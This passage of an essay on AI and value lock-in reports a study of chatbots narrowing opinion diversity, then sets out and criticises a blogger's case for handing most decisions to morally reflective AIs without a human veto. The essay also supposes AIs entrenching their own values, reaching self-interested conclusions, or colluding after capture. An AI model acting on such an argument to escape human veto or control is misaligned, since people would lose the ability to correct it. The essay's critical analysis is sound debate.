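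They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, that had learned its view from them. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. It is weaker evidence about people, because every participant was a copy of one model with instructions on how far to trust the authority.

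The third test used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts from users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend in variety turned downwards when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could test.

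Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may differ from the old one in many ways besides having newer data, and people who mention fewer moral concepts to a chatbot don't necessarily hold fewer moral views. The study gives developers a good reason to run controlled trials, but it doesn't show that chatbots are locking in anyone's values.

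Giving each user a personal AI wouldn't necessarily help. In the model, a loop can form between just one person and one AI if they trust each other too much. Ruth's views would then be protected from the majority's influence, but they might become fixed on whatever she happened to think first.

### The case for handing decisions to reflective AIs

Some people think the greater danger is that humans will stay in charge and lock in their own mistakes. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, made this case while visiting Forethought, a research organisation, though he was giving his personal view. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues roughly as follows:

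1. Over very long periods, our values will either stay much as they are or change greatly.
2. If they stay as they are, they will preserve our moral errors, and nearly every past society has made terrible ones.
3. If they change without guidance, the values that spread most easily will win, whether or not they are good.
4. AIs that reason carefully about morality could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people.
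5. We should therefore hand most high-stakes decisions to such AIs once they are ready.

To be ready for a transfer of control, the AIs would have to be free of hidden motives, good at philosophy, consistent, highly intelligent and successful in tests on less important decisions. They would also have to remain willing to revise their values. They should follow objective moral truths if any exist, and otherwise seek a compromise among the moral views that people would reach on reflection. According to an interview by Forethought, the transfer could happen through elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds or a gradual loss of human control that nobody formally decides on.

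The opening choice leaves out the option of keeping a procedure stable while letting the values it produces change, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for voting and reflection. Bentham's Bulldog considers a partial lock-in, but mainly one that divides territory, with people controlling the solar system and AIs deciding about the rest of space. That might be a reasonable bargain, since most people care little about distant galaxies. But it wouldn't settle whether Ruth controls her house, because the people governing the solar system could still overrule her.

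He also argues that human control may have little value in itself. We already let representatives decide for us, and better decisions might benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say. This is a serious argument about how to treat other minds, but it is weaker for decisions that affect only the person who would lose that say.

He responds to the worry about lock-in by arguing that keeping power in human hands can be irreversible too, since humans have maintained harmful institutions for very long periods. He would train the AIs to fear lock-in, and if the transfer came early, he would want a legal process for people to take power back. Critics reply that the two risks aren't symmetrical, because people who keep power can still hand it over later, while people who have given it to a vastly more capable system can recover it only if the system lets them. The critics seem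 right, especially because he wants most decisions transferred only after AIs are immensely superior. His conditions would also let the AIs make their values permanent once they were confident enough that those values were correct, so the AIs would decide when to stop revising them.

He opposes a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works when everyone agrees on the goal, as chess players do, but when people and AIs disagree about goals, greater skill doesn't determine whose goals should prevail.

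Critics raise three further difficulties. The first is how anyone could tell that an AI was good at moral philosophy. The essay suggests asking philosophers and designing tests, but philosophers disagree about the hardest questions. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and that success isn't guaranteed.

Another risk is capture, since anyone who could secretly rewrite the AIs would control every institution that relied on them. One proposal would require AIs from several companies to agree before acting, with investigators checking for collusion. This would make a takeover harder, though systems trained on similar data might share the same blind spots.

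AIs that reflect on their values might reach conclusions that are bad for people, such as that they should pursue their own interests and cooperate only with those strong enough to offer something in return. One reply is that we already have reason to act on any value we would endorse on reflection, just as someone has reason not to drink from a poisoned glass even if she doesn't know about the poison. But learning about the poison changes what she does without changing her wish to live. Moral reflection might change the wish itself, and then it is less clear why she should act now on the values she would come to hold.

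### Keeping change possible

A system's powers could lapse unless people vote to renew them. Under that rule, if 60 of the 100 people have come to dislike the system, they can end it by refusing to renew its powers. If its powers instead continue until two-thirds vote to withdraw them, the 60 are too few to end it. Each vote would have to include people who had joined since the last one, and someone other than the system should write the question.

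Renewal protects people less if the system has shaped their opinions. This could be checked by asking a random group of volunteers to do without its advice on disputed questions, then comparing their views with everyone else's. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised trials to measure such effects. A difference would show that the system was changing people's opinions, though people would still have to judge whether it had informed or manipulated them.

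A vote to withdraw power must also take effect. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change it by voting. Whether people could reverse the arrangement would then depend on the institution's goals. They imagine an institution that aims to keep its power, obey a population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want to replace the institution, it would have to give up one of these aims. Designers who want a reversible system must therefore make sure it would give up its power rather than either of the other aims. People would also need to keep the skills and equipment to manage without it.

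Dividing power among several institutions would preserve some of the outside pressure that ended past regimes. But rival institutions may feel forced to adopt whatever values help them compete, and they might be unable to act together against a common danger. Division can also become a form of lock-in, because if many groups sent settlers into space in different directions, they might never be able to coordinate again.

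The remaining safeguard is delay. Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time deciding what to do with the future. This would give people a chance to find mistakes before they became permanent. But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting first, and an authority strong enough to do that for centuries could itself become impossible to remove. Delay also does more harm in some decisions than in others. People could take another thousand years to agree about distant galaxies and lose very little, but a patient who needs a cure that only an advanced AI could find may have only a few months to live.
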